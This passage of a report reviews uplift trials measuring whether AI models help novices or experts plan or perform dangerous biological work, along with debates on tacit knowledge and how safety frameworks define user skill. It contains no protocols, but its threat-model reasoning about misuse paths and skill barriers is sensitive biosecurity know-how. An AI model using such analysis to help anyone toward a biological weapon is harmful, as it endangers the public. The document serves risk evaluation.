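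Most samples are small and consist of whoever is easiest to reach. The trials that Paskov and colleagues discussed ranged from fewer than 20 participants to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110, and most recruited through partner organisations, social media or direct approaches. The Los Alamos pilot had ten participants, all employees of the laboratory with no hands-on experience of biology. Its researchers thought a truly representative sample was "probably impossible".

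Small samples are a particular problem if only a few people would succeed. Suppose a model enables one person in a hundred to do something dangerous. The probability that a group of 45, about the size of each group in the Amazon trial, contains no such person is:

0.99^45 ≈ 0.64

The trial would miss the effect nearly two times in three. For a highly dedicated attacker, the Los Alamos researchers suggest starting with a treatment group of at least 100, but a group of 100 would still contain no such person about 37% of the time.

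Skill with AI also varies, and frameworks seldom mention it. One of RAND's interviewees, who worked at an AI company, expected little uplift for a complete beginner who had never used generative AI. The same person might succeed after six months of practice. In a trial, one group may happen to contain better AI users, which makes the comparison unfair, and all the participants may be less practised than the attacker they represent. Gupta and colleagues tried to balance the groups, which addresses the unfair comparison but not the lack of practice.

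People's skill with AI also changes over time. A model that gives students little help this year may give similar students more help next year, once they have learned to use such systems. A developer that keeps a model on sale for two years would therefore be relying on an outdated assumption about users' skill.

### RAND's guidance on trials

The interviewees suggested that researchers handle differences in AI skill by measuring it during recruitment, spreading each level evenly across the groups, training everyone before the task, or adjusting for it in the analysis. The right choice depends on the assumed user. Training suits a trial about a patient attacker who would learn to use the model well, but it would exaggerate what an impulsive attacker could do right away.

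Other suggestions protect the comparison between groups. Developers can guarantee that the model will not change during the study, since one interviewee had noticed a model refusing more requests after an update. Researchers can keep the groups apart, lend the comparison group restricted laptops, and let participants admit afterwards, without penalty, that they used a forbidden tool. AI agents could rehearse the task to find its faults, but Paskov and colleagues advise against using them in place of people.

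Their broadest recommendation is to base decisions on several trials with different designs, because no single trial can settle whether a model is safe. They also advise researchers to state clearly whom they recruited, or readers may apply the result to people the trial did not include. The advice comes from people who have run such trials, and nobody has yet tested most of it systematically. Fourteen of the 16 interviewees worked at institutions in the United States and only one worked at an AI company, so developers' experience may be missing.

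### Reporting who took part

A reader can judge a stand-in only if the developer describes that person. One of RAND's interviewees complained that model reports often leave out whether participants had a day or a week, and whether they took a multiple-choice exam or planned something in depth. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a reporting standard with 28 criteria for chemical and biological tests, after consulting 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society.

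The first version of STREAM covers benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks that a model answers by itself. Its criteria also cover human participants, because developers often compare a model's score with a human one. A report should describe who the participants were and how the developer recruited them. The template also has spaces for their education, experience, time, tools and rewards, and for likely biases in the sample. Without these details, readers can't tell whether a model that scores "above human average" was compared with students or with leading virologists.

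McCaslin and colleagues offer only provisional guidance for uplift trials. They want samples to represent the most relevant users, but acknowledge that researchers must make assumptions because they cannot recruit terrorists. They also recommend that researchers report how they chose the task and whether they consulted specialists. If a detail is too dangerous to publish, the developer can show it to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and include that body's statement in the report.

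STREAM grades how fully a developer describes a test, not how good the test is. A developer could therefore get full marks after testing the wrong people. Readers would at least be able to notice, as they can with the Amazon study, because its lower and upper limits for participants are public.

### Separate results for each level of expertise

Even a good description of one group of participants does not show how much another group would have gained. Chan and colleagues therefore called in 2026 for developers to report uplift separately for each relevant user group and level of expertise. They point out that people gain in different ways. Experts from a neighbouring field may use a model to work in an unfamiliar one. Lone attackers get information and troubleshooting help but are still limited by their own practical skill, while organised groups can pool skills and equipment. Insiders may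 be able to avoid the checks that would stop anyone else.

They also call for separate measurements of finding information, planning, troubleshooting, doing physical work and recovering from failure. The Amazon trial covers a small part of this range, since its participants played lone actors and only wrote plans.

The main objection to testing several levels of expertise is the difficulty and expense of recruiting enough people. Amazon's study needed about 130 red teams for each domain and invited about 13 people for every usable one. Testing three levels in all four domains would take about 1,600 red teams and, at the same rate, invitations to more than 20,000 people. Specialists would be harder to find than students, and their time is more expensive. A developer could reduce the number by testing several levels only in the domain that worries it most, or by leaving out the crossover group,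 though without that group it could not measure revisionist uplift.

Comparing subgroups in existing results would cost much less than running a new trial. The Los Alamos researchers recommend recording each participant's background as fully as ethics rules allow. Amazon's survey recorded coursework and degree status, so the company could compare participants who had taken one course with those close to finishing a degree. Each group had only about 45 people, so the subgroups would be too small for a firm conclusion. But if the near-graduates gained much more than the beginners, that would be a strong reason to raise the limit on participants' prior training in the next trial.

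## What have trials with non-experts found?

Active Site, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI in biology, ran the largest laboratory trial of AI help for novices in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that 153 people spent eight weeks on five tasks that together model the laboratory work of producing a virus. Access to AI models made no significant difference to how many of them finished the core tasks.

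The researchers excluded anyone with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques, but coursework and degrees did not count against applicants. A biology graduate with little laboratory experience could therefore join, although Amazon's biology trial would have excluded them. Most participants (81%) were undergraduates. Half came from biological sciences, about a third from other scientific and technical fields, and the rest from the humanities and elsewhere.

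An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 people to work with AI models and the internet, and 76 to work with the internet alone. The first group could use the newest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without the usual safety filters. Everyone had four hours of training in using such models before being assigned to a group. They then worked alone in an equipped laboratory, with goals but no instructions. They had to pick their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

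Four people with models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. The ratio of the two rates is 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the data fit both a large relative loss and a large relative gain. The difference in percentage points is more informative, and a rough calculation from the counts puts it between 10 points worse with models and 7 points better. The researchers had planned for a rise from 18.8% to 40.4%, and a gain of that size looks very unlikely for these users and models. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* concludes that the result gives "some confidence there was not a large effect".

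Forecasters had expected more people to finish. Before the trial, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?* Hong and colleagues cite forecasts that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the group with models would finish. Because so few people succeeded in either group, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

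Models seemed to help more with some parts of the work. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, a difference that narrowly missed the usual standard of significance (P = 0.059). People with models also succeeded about six days sooner. Among the 128 participants who attended nearly every session, the gap was significant, but this comparison is weaker because the people who dropped out may have differed between the groups.

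Hong and colleagues then combined all five tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI help multiplies the chance of success at a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than the main result, and the range includes no effect. Still, people with models got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

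A second trial could not easily confirm such a small effect by counting the people who finish. If models raised completion by a factor of 1.42, from 6.6% to 9.4%, a trial would need about 1,500 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Counting completed steps requires far fewer people, but someone can complete more steps and still produce nothing.

The researchers also checked whether a participant's background changed the benefit, but only the cell task had enough successes to test this. In that task, the benefit did not differ significantly with biology experience. But 84% of participants scored 10 or below on a 30-point survey of experience, so this is little evidence about graduates with real laboratory practice.

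### Bad advice or unskilled hands?

Some readers took the result as a sign that *tacit knowledge*, the know-how people gain by doing, still protects against novices. Others attributed it to the models of the time. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, written for SecureBio and RAND in November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans tested these explanations using the participants' conversations and laboratory notebooks. They focused on one core task in which people had to choose which pieces of DNA to use from a supplied set, and how to join them, before doing anything by hand.

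| Stage of the task | People in the group with models |
|---|---|
| Joined the trial | 77 |
| Requested materials | 60 |
| Used the right pieces in their last attempt | 33 |
| Also used the right method | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 participants as choosing correctly because their requests included the right pieces. Many had also requested wrong pieces and then used them. Of the people counted as choosing correctly, 12 of 56 (21%) succeeded at the bench on the original count, compared with 12 of 29 (41%) on the new one. The new count therefore attributes much of the failure to choices participants made beforehand, often on a model's advice, rather than to their bench skills.

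The 41% success rate is probably too high for novices in general, because people who chose correctly may have been more careful or more able, and those who chose wrongly might have failed in the lab anyway. If all 60 had chosen correctly and succeeded at that rate, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12, and they would still have had two other core tasks to complete. Bad advice also can't fully explain the low numbers, since few people in the internet group finished the core sequence either.

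Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make these mistakes and handle badly written questions much better than the 2025 models did. This is good evidence that one obstacle has shrunk, but it doesn't show how many novices would now finish, because better early advice would also affect the later tasks. Participants might reach those tasks with weeks to spare, or they might meet problems that few people in 2025 got far enough to encounter. Measuring the net effect would take a new trial with a new comparison group.

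### The Los Alamos pilot

The task in the Los Alamos pilot was much easier. Its ten novices attempted a common three-day procedure with harmless bacteria. Five had OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and five had only the internet. Three of the five with the model completed the procedure on the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it.

If the model had made no difference, random assignment would have produced a split at least this favourable about one time in four, so *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* does not claim statistical significance. After a second attempt, the totals were four of five with the model and, according to the paper, three of five without it. But the paper describes only two successes without the model, one on each attempt.

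Specialists also helped participants who were stuck, so the pilot did not measure what novices could do alone. The researchers concluded that their task had "low resolving power", since people without AI could mostly complete it. Active Site had the opposite problem, because almost nobody could complete its core sequence. The right level of difficulty lies between the two and depends on how skilled the participants are.

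### Trials of written plans

Most earlier trials involved only written work. RAND's 2024 study randomly assigned 15 teams of several types to plan a biological attack using either the internet alone or the internet and a language model. According to a summary by Gupta and colleagues, the viability of the plans did not differ significantly between the two groups (P = 0.64). If the models had no effect, a difference at least this large would appear about 64% of the time. The models dated from the summer of 2023, so the result is now mainly of historical interest.

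OpenAI's study from the same year is more useful for comparing levels of skill. Some of its 50 experts and 50 students had GPT-4, and the others had only the internet. On a ten-point scale, average accuracy was 0.88 points higher for experts with GPT-4 than for those without it, and 0.25 points higher for students. Completeness was 0.82 points higher for experts and 0.41 for students. The experts' gains were larger on both measures, although people who know more might be expected to have less to gain. But the effects were not statistically significant, so the study can't establish that experts benefited more.

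Anthropic found a larger effect in 2025. In its trial, described in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), groups of eight to ten contractors had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and another also had a version of Claude without safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed list of steps. Anthropic reported that participants with Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as those without it.

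That figure comes from small groups and measures the quality of a document, not the chance of a successful attack. Anthropic still released Opus 4 with stronger safeguards, calling this "a precautionary and provisional action", according to *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?* (Ho and Berg, 2025).

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested a narrower kind of writing, laboratory procedures. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) found that non-experts with models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible procedure compared with people using only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). The institute also checked some AI-generated procedures in a laboratory, which makes its measure of feasibility more convincing than graders' opinions alone. However, the later trial by Gupta and colleagues confirmed material uplift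 only for radiological plans, so models do not always improve what people write.

### Test answers and the Virology Capabilities Test

The clearest gains come from tests that people take at a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) recruited two groups of novices for *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. Ten people from fields such as English, philosophy and political science answered written questions, alternating between working with and without models. Another 47, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, did longer computing tasks, with each person working either only with models or only without them. Participants had up to 13 hours for the most demanding tasks.

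Across eight sets of tasks, access to models multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 4.16 (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), and accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%. People with models did better on seven of the eight sets, but the written results depend heavily on ten people. Some participants had experience testing language models, so they may have been better at using AI than an ordinary novice.

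The exception was a long virology task, on which people scored 58% without models and 53% with them. The researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper, and they suspect this removed most of the models' advantage because participants no longer had to find the relevant literature. If so, that one paper helped participants about as much as access to several frontier models, and a trial's result can depend on the materials its organisers provide.

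One of the sets was the *Virology Capabilities Test* (VCT), which asks about laboratory methods and why experiments fail. Specialists wrote and reviewed its questions, which exclude explicitly hazardous material. Each question lists several statements, and an answer is correct only if it selects all the true ones and no false ones. Random guessing on a question with four statements would be correct about 6% of the time.

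| Who answered | VCT score |
|---|---|
| Novices with the internet | 5.1% |
| Expert virologists with the internet | 22.2% |
| Novices with models | 27.7% |
| Models alone | Roughly 55% to 61% |

Without models, the novices did about as well as random guessing. With models, they scored higher than the experts, who had 15 to 30 minutes for each question. Scores for models alone are harder to compare, because they depend on the model and on which questions the developer uses. For example, *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) leaves out the 172 of 279 questions that need images. Experts scored 21.1% on the remaining questions, close to their score on the full set.

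A good VCT score shows that the knowledge is available to someone who can ask for it. It does not show that a novice with a model is now better than a virologist, because the test supplies a well-formed question in technical language, whereas a person at the bench has to notice that something is wrong and work out what to ask. Hong and colleagues make this point about benchmarks in general, which often contain questions written by experts but are used to make predictions about novices.

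### Why the figures differ so much

Some of the difference is arithmetic, because the headline numbers are not all the same kind of ratio.

| Study | What participants produced | Reported effect | What the figure compares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | Laboratory results | 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62) | Chances of success at a typical task |
| Anthropic, 2025 | An attack plan | 2.53 | Average scores |
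| Zhang and colleagues | Test answers and computing work | 4.16 (2.63 to 6.87) | Odds of being correct |
| UK AISI | A laboratory procedure | 4.7 (2.8 to 7.9) | Odds of writing a feasible one |

Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and when success is fairly common, a ratio of odds is noticeably larger than the matching ratio of chances. Suppose that 20% of the internet users in the UK study had written a feasible procedure. Multiplying their odds by 4.7 would raise the share to 54%, or 2.7 times as many people. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reported the 4.7 figure as "almost five times more likely", which would be accurate only if very few people succeeded without AI.

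The rest of the difference comes from what participants had to do. Answering a test question takes one correct judgement, while writing a plan takes many. But nobody has to carry out the plan, and a model can write one fluently enough to hide its gaps. Laboratory work also requires equipment, timing and manual skill, and a mistake at any stage can ruin the result.

These extra stages can make a real effect almost impossible to detect. Suppose a model doubles the share of people with a sound plan from 30% to 60%, and a tenth of those with a sound plan succeed in the lab. The overall success rate then doubles from 3% to 6%. In a trial with 77 people in each group, that would mean about two successes without the model and five with it, a difference that chance could easily produce.

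The length of a trial also matters. Active Site's participants had eight weeks and unlimited attempts, so those without models could learn from their failures and catch up. Someone writing a plan in two days gets no such feedback. Part of what a model provides in a short trial may therefore be a head start, which matters less to a patient attacker. No study has put the same people through a test, a plan and laboratory work, so nobody knows how much each explanation contributes.

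### Why novices got less than the models could give

On the VCT, the models raised novices' scores by about 23 percentage points. If the novices had copied the answers of a model that scored 55% to 61%, they would have gained 50 to 56 points, more than twice as much. Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern on a test of molecular biology, where novices with models scored 25% and the best model alone scored 49%.

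One reason is that novices can't easily tell a good answer from a bad one. Most novices with access to models (83%) tried to check the models' answers, and about half expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models. A person who knows little biology may reject a correct answer because it looks strange, or choose the more confidently worded of two replies. Zhang and colleagues found that novices who deferred more to the models tended to do better.

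Deferring to the model does not always help a novice. In the Active Site transcripts, models often recommended the wrong materials, and a novice who followed this advice would have failed. Deferring helps when the model is right more often than the user, which was true of the tests but not of every decision in the laboratory. An expert can spot the bad advice and reject it, so a trial with experts might find more benefit from the same model.

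Novices also used the models unevenly. In the Active Site trial, 40% of those with models never uploaded a picture, although a photograph might have helped a model identify what had gone wrong. Use ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens, the fragments of text that models process. People who used the models more, or uploaded more pictures, were not significantly more successful at growing cells. Using the models more apparently did not make up for using them poorly, and four hours of training may have been too little to teach participants to use them well.

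Text may also be a poor way to teach manual work. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model. At Los Alamos, an earlier version of ChatGPT with video and audio repeatedly told volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had none. The o1 model did not have that problem, but its long answers slowed people down.

Novices using models occasionally outscored the models alone. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, novices with models scored 28% and the best model alone scored 21%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that going back and forth with a model helps on open-ended problems. But a few participants had found some of the exam's questions posted online, so the comparison may overstate the novices' advantage.

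This gap between models and their users affects how developers interpret their own tests. Anthropic tested Opus 4 on 33 questions about biological weapons, using the model as a stand-in for an "uplifted novice". The threshold for concern was matching or beating experts with doctorates on at least 27 questions, and Opus 4 beat them on 17. This method assumes that a novice would get everything out of the model. The assumption is cautious when a model scores below the threshold, because a real novice would probably do worse, but a model reaching the threshold doesn't show whether any novice could do the same.

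### The missing trials with 2026 models

No published laboratory trial has tested novices with 2026 models. The Amazon study appeared in July 2026, but it tested written plans, and Anthropic's trials of Mythos 5 recruited people with doctorates. Transformer reported in 2025 that unpublished studies by the UK AI Security Institute had found that "novices can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" with AI. But five people in Active Site's internet group also succeeded at a hard set of tasks, so the important figure is how many more novices succeed with a model than without one.

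In a post for METR (2026), one of the Active Site researchers explains why such trials are rare. Four frontier models came out while the study was running, and companies usually have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. The trial cost $1.9 million, which is within the range of what leading biology benchmarks cost, but it also took the full attention of four people for more than a year. The post proposes running large trials about twice a year and using benchmarks for the models released in between. This would work only if companies could still tighten a model's safeguards after release, which they can't do once anyone can download the model.

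According to the same post, trials may underestimate the danger, partly because others may later build better tools around the same model. The post also describes trials of expert teams on novel threats as necessary but much harder, partly because success at original research is difficult to define.

The lack of new laboratory results has already limited attempts to put numbers on thresholds. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) tried to derive common limits for several companies from expected harm, using a formula much like the one for added harm. They produced an illustrative calculation for cyberattacks but concluded that the public evidence on biology was too thin to support any number.

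## Is schooling the right measure of skill?

Most frameworks that describe a user's skill in any detail do so by education. Anthropic's example of a novice has an undergraduate STEM degree, and Microsoft's expert has doctoral-level education. Active Site instead chose its novices by how long they had practised the main laboratory techniques. The two methods select different people. A physics graduate who has never worked in a biology laboratory has the degree in Anthropic's example, but a technician who left school at 18 and has worked in one for ten years does not.

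Critics of using degrees to measure skill argue that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which a degree does not guarantee and written advice may not convey. If they are right, a developer that relies on degrees could misjudge both who can act on a model's help and how useful that help is.

### The forms of tacit knowledge

*Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a post from the University of Virginia, traces the idea of tacit knowledge to two twentieth-century thinkers. Friedrich von Hayek used it to explain how buyers and sellers act on local knowledge they can't fully put into words. Michael Polanyi argued that scientists rely on know-how they absorb through tradition and practice. Olvera's *Tacit Knowledge* gives the laboratory example of an instruction to transfer a liquid "gently". How gently depends on the substance, the volume and the tool, and a beginner can ruin a sample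 without knowing why.

In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies past weapons programmes at George Mason University, classifies tacit knowledge by who holds it. She writes that personal knowledge belongs to one individual, who may not be aware of having it, and that others acquire it only by working alongside that person for a long time. Communal knowledge belongs to a team and tends to disappear when the team splits up. Institutions also hold tacit knowledge in their culture and the way they organise work. A degree is at most evidence of personal knowledge.

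Tacit knowledge can also be classified by why it is hard to pass on. "Weak" tacit knowledge could be written down but usually isn't, while "somatic" knowledge is muscle memory and similar physical skill. A language model can plausibly supply the weak kind. It can also describe a hand movement, but the user still has to practise it.

This limits what a written test of tacit knowledge can show. In *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI reported results on unpublished multiple-choice questions, some of which were meant to be answerable only by people who had tried the procedure themselves. Every model tested scored above 63%, the 80th-percentile score among experts with doctorates, but none scored above the experts' consensus score of 80%. These results suggest that models have picked up a good deal of weak tacit knowledge. They don't measure somatic knowledge, such as how to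 keep a steady hand, because answering multiple-choice questions takes no physical skill.

However, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that models can provide "some kinds" of tacit knowledge and can now give tailored advice in real time through video and audio. Such advice might correct beginners' technique as they work, if it is more reliable than the video help that volunteers received at Los Alamos.

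### The case from past weapons programmes

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues from history. In the Hear This Idea interview *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, she describes her oral history of the American and Soviet bioweapons programmes. She thinks analysts have wrongly borrowed their reasoning from nuclear weapons, where access to materials and technology is a central concern. Biological equipment has many legitimate uses and is on general sale, so she looks elsewhere for the barrier to bioweapons.

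One of her cases is a Soviet weapon that a Russian institute designed and a factory in Kazakhstan had to produce. The factory received detailed instructions and samples but still took five years to produce the weapon. Its staff could not fill the gaps in their knowledge until scientists from the institute came to work beside them. They then needed three more years of experiments to adapt the process to the site, and the weapon they made differed from the original.

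Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012), in *Barriers to bioweapons*, found the same constraints in South Africa's programme and in the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, although small groups might be expected to avoid the problems of a large bureaucracy. She argues that secrecy makes the constraints worse, because people hiding their work can't share knowledge freely. Aum had an estimated $1 billion and a team that included doctors, engineers and microbiologists, yet a biological attack it attempted harmed nobody. Olvera attributes the failure to a lack of experience with the specific steps involved.

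Ben Ouagrham-Gormley doubts that AI does much to change this for beginners. They can't tell when a model's advice is wrong, and even perfect instructions don't give them the skill to carry out the work or adapt it to their own equipment. She expects AI to help experts diagnose problems, though they would still have to test its suggestions in the laboratory.

The Soviet case is strong evidence that written instructions can fail even among professionals, but weaker evidence about a lone attacker, because the factory had to produce a military weapon at scale. A small group that needs much less material and doesn't care about meeting a military standard might avoid some of the factory's difficulties.

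### SecureBio's reply

In October 2026, SecureBio scientists Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, with four colleagues, replied in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the simplest path to biological misuse requires only foundational laboratory skills. They argued that critics combine easy and difficult skills into one barrier that looks higher than it is. The paper also estimates how long each kind of skill takes to acquire.

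| Skill | Time to acquire |
|---|---|
| Basic manual techniques | Days with supervision, weeks without |
| Following a procedure in order and on time | Weeks to months |
| Recognising common failures | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a procedure to local conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that nobody has documented | Years |

Jia and colleagues accept that the expert judgement needed for the last skill is a real barrier for novices, but they think some dangerous outcomes do not require it. They point out that American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, and that about 7,500 students enter iGEM, a competition in engineering biological systems, each year. Teenagers have also grown gene-edited bacteria at home. Training materials are widely available, and many procedures tolerate a fair amount of error.

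These figures show that ordinary people can learn laboratory work, but most of them had teachers, working equipment and a legitimate reason to ask for help. The estimates of learning times are based on the scientists' own experience, about 60 years in total, not on a trial. The scientists' central claim about the simplest path is also hard for outsiders to check, because defending it fully in public would require describing the path.

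In *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2025), Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey of RAND went further. They want analysts to stop presuming that a weapon requires tacit knowledge, because they think such knowledge breaks down into separate abilities that a model could explain in words. Their main example is Anders Breivik, who had no formal scientific training but used online sources to teach himself to make a bomb. His notes show that he had to choose between methods and solve unexpected problems, not just follow a recipe. Brent and McKelvey assert that his work was more complex than the laboratory manipulations used with animal viruses.

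Complexity may be the wrong comparison, because living material can die or become contaminated in ways that chemicals cannot. Breivik and Aum are also single cases, Breivik chosen because he succeeded and Aum often cited because it failed, so neither can show how often people like them would succeed. A reader with laboratory experience replied to Olvera that Aum was a case of "freakish incompetence" and that first-year college skills would be plenty. Still, both cases fit poorly with a definition based on schooling, since the group with specialists failed and the man without scientific training succeeded.

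### Facts in dispute and different tasks

Part of the disagreement arises because the two sides are considering different tasks. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley wants assessors to consider a weapon's whole development, including production at scale and delivery. Jia and colleagues discuss non-experts completing laboratory procedures for producing a pathogen. Beginners could learn enough to complete those procedures and still be unable to develop a weapon, produce it at scale and deliver it. Both sides agree that expert judgement takes years to acquire.

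They do disagree about facts, including whether a beginner without a mentor can learn enough for even the simplest path, and whether that path can succeed without adaptation to local conditions, which takes months to years on SecureBio's own scale. The expectations below are inferences from the two positions.

| Observation | If tacit knowledge is the main barrier | If basic skills are enough |
|---|---|---|
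| Novices get accurate advice but no mentor | Few finish | Many more finish than with poor advice |
| Novices get several more months to practise alone | Slow improvement, with repeated unexplained failures | Most routine errors disappear |
| Trained people repeat a familiar procedure in a new laboratory | Long delays while they adapt it | Short delays for routine work |
| A mentor replaces the AI model | A large improvement | A small improvement on basic tasks |

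The Active Site trial doesn't fit clearly in either column. Few participants had finished the core tasks after eight weeks, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that anyone can learn the work quickly. But on SecureBio's scale, learning to follow a procedure reliably can take months, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that models had often given participants bad advice. A trial with accurate models and a third group taught by a human mentor would better distinguish these explanations. If the mentored group did far better than the group with models, the group with models would be lacking something that mentors convey and models don't.

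Ben Ouagrham-Gormley proposes that researchers gather a different kind of evidence by observing scientists who use AI in their experiments and recording what difficulties they meet and how they solve them. This would reveal much about expert uplift but less about beginners, who may not get far enough to meet the same difficulties.

Revill and Jefferson take a middle position, arguing that information and communications technology has partly eroded some aspects of tacit knowledge. On this view, an assessor should ask which aspects a given model erodes, and for whom.

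### Other measures of skill

If a degree is a poor guide to practical ability, developers could describe the user by experience and resources instead. In a trial, they need to check these to confirm that participants resemble the user in the framework. After release, they may want to check whether a particular customer does. The entries in this table are judgements.

| Measure | Can a developer check it in a trial? | Can it check a customer? | Could AI or automation replace it? |
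|---|---|---|---|
| Hands-on hours | Yes, with a survey and a practical test | Rarely | Partly, through live guidance and robots |
| Money | Yes, by setting a budget | Only roughly, from spending | Partly, by replacing paid advice but not materials |
| Time | Yes, by setting a deadline | No | Partly, by speeding up planning but not biological growth |
| Laboratory access | Yes, by providing it | Partly, from an employer or university | Partly, if an automated laboratory accepts the work |
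| Team size | Yes, by forming teams | Poorly, since people can share an account | Partly, for planning but less for physical work |
| Hired services | Yes, by allowing or forbidding them | No, though the supplier could | They already replace some skill |
| Practice with AI | Yes, with a short test | Partly, from usage records | Largely, as models and tools become easier to use |

Hours of hands-on experience come closest to what critics of degrees care about, but they are a crude measure of skill. Someone who has spent 500 hours repeating one technique may not know what to do when a different one fails. A short practical test would be better. A developer could give one to participants before a trial, using harmless materials, but could not test millions of customers this way.

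Time and laboratory access matter most in combination, because a beginner with both can get the hours of practice they lack. SecureBio estimates that someone with a laboratory and six months could learn the routine skills, which would make their starting experience much less important. Someone with only a weekend must rely on the skills they already have. Zhang also distinguishes a laboratory the attacker owns from one somebody else controls, because an employer or university can withdraw its permission.

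Money is easier to specify than skill but does not reliably buy it, as Aum's failure suggests. Headcount is also an imperfect measure of skill. Zhang also grades teams by their leadership and defined roles, which captures more than size alone. But five people who met last week have little communal knowledge, even if they divide the work well.

Hiring a company to do a difficult step could reduce the skill an attacker needs, but the attacker would still have to do the remaining steps and hide the purpose of the order. Olvera expects legitimate laboratories to refuse the most dangerous work but acknowledges that this assumes proper regulation, which is not yet in place. Olvera also accepts that robots can take over many of the small judgements that experienced scientists make, but existing systems suit particular workflows and experts must calibrate each new one. Even the most sceptical biosecurity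 experts Olvera interviewed thought general-purpose laboratory robots could eventually make expertise much easier to transfer.

Zhang's scale for practice with AI has middle levels for people who run a model themselves, build tools around it or change it directly. A developer can observe some of this activity in its customers' records, but it can't observe what people do with an open-weight model after they download it.

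No single measure is enough, but a definition can combine several and still be short. In Zhang's summary, RAND describes an OC2 cyber operation as the work of one person who is proficient in information security and has a few weeks, personal equipment and up to $10,000. A biological version would need to add bench experience and laboratory access.

### What follows for definitions

An invented example shows why the kind of obstacle matters for a threshold. Suppose 100 STEM graduates attempt a task that requires both sound advice and bench skill, and that having one is independent of having the other. Without the model, 30% have sound advice. With the model, 90% do.

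| Graduates with enough bench skill | Successes without the model | Successes with it |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3 | 9 |
| 50% | 15 | 45 |
| 100% | 30 | 90 |

A written test would show the same improvement in every row, because it measures only the advice. If bench skill is scarce, a developer that judges danger by this test may decide too early that its model significantly helps people with STEM degrees. It would then impose safeguards while most of those graduates still couldn't complete the work, and some of the burden would fall on legitimate biologists. The same threshold could also trigger safeguards too late for the technician without a degree, who might need only the advice.

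If bad advice held the graduates back, a better model removes that obstacle even if their schooling and manual skill stay the same. A reassuring trial of last year's model would then be a poor reason to release this year's without safeguards. Such a release is also harder to undo than an unnecessary filter, especially if the model is open-weight.

A category from Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's earlier work would make degrees less misleading. As Zhang describes it, she places "sub-experts" between novices and experts. They have advanced theoretical knowledge and expertise in their discipline but no practical experience of developing weapons. The biologists and chemists with doctorates whom Anthropic called "non-expert" in its trials of Mythos 5 would probably be sub-experts.

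A framework could keep the degree to describe what the user understands and list the user's hands-on experience separately. It should also state whether the user has somewhere to practise and, as Anthropic's 2024 policy did, how much time the user has.
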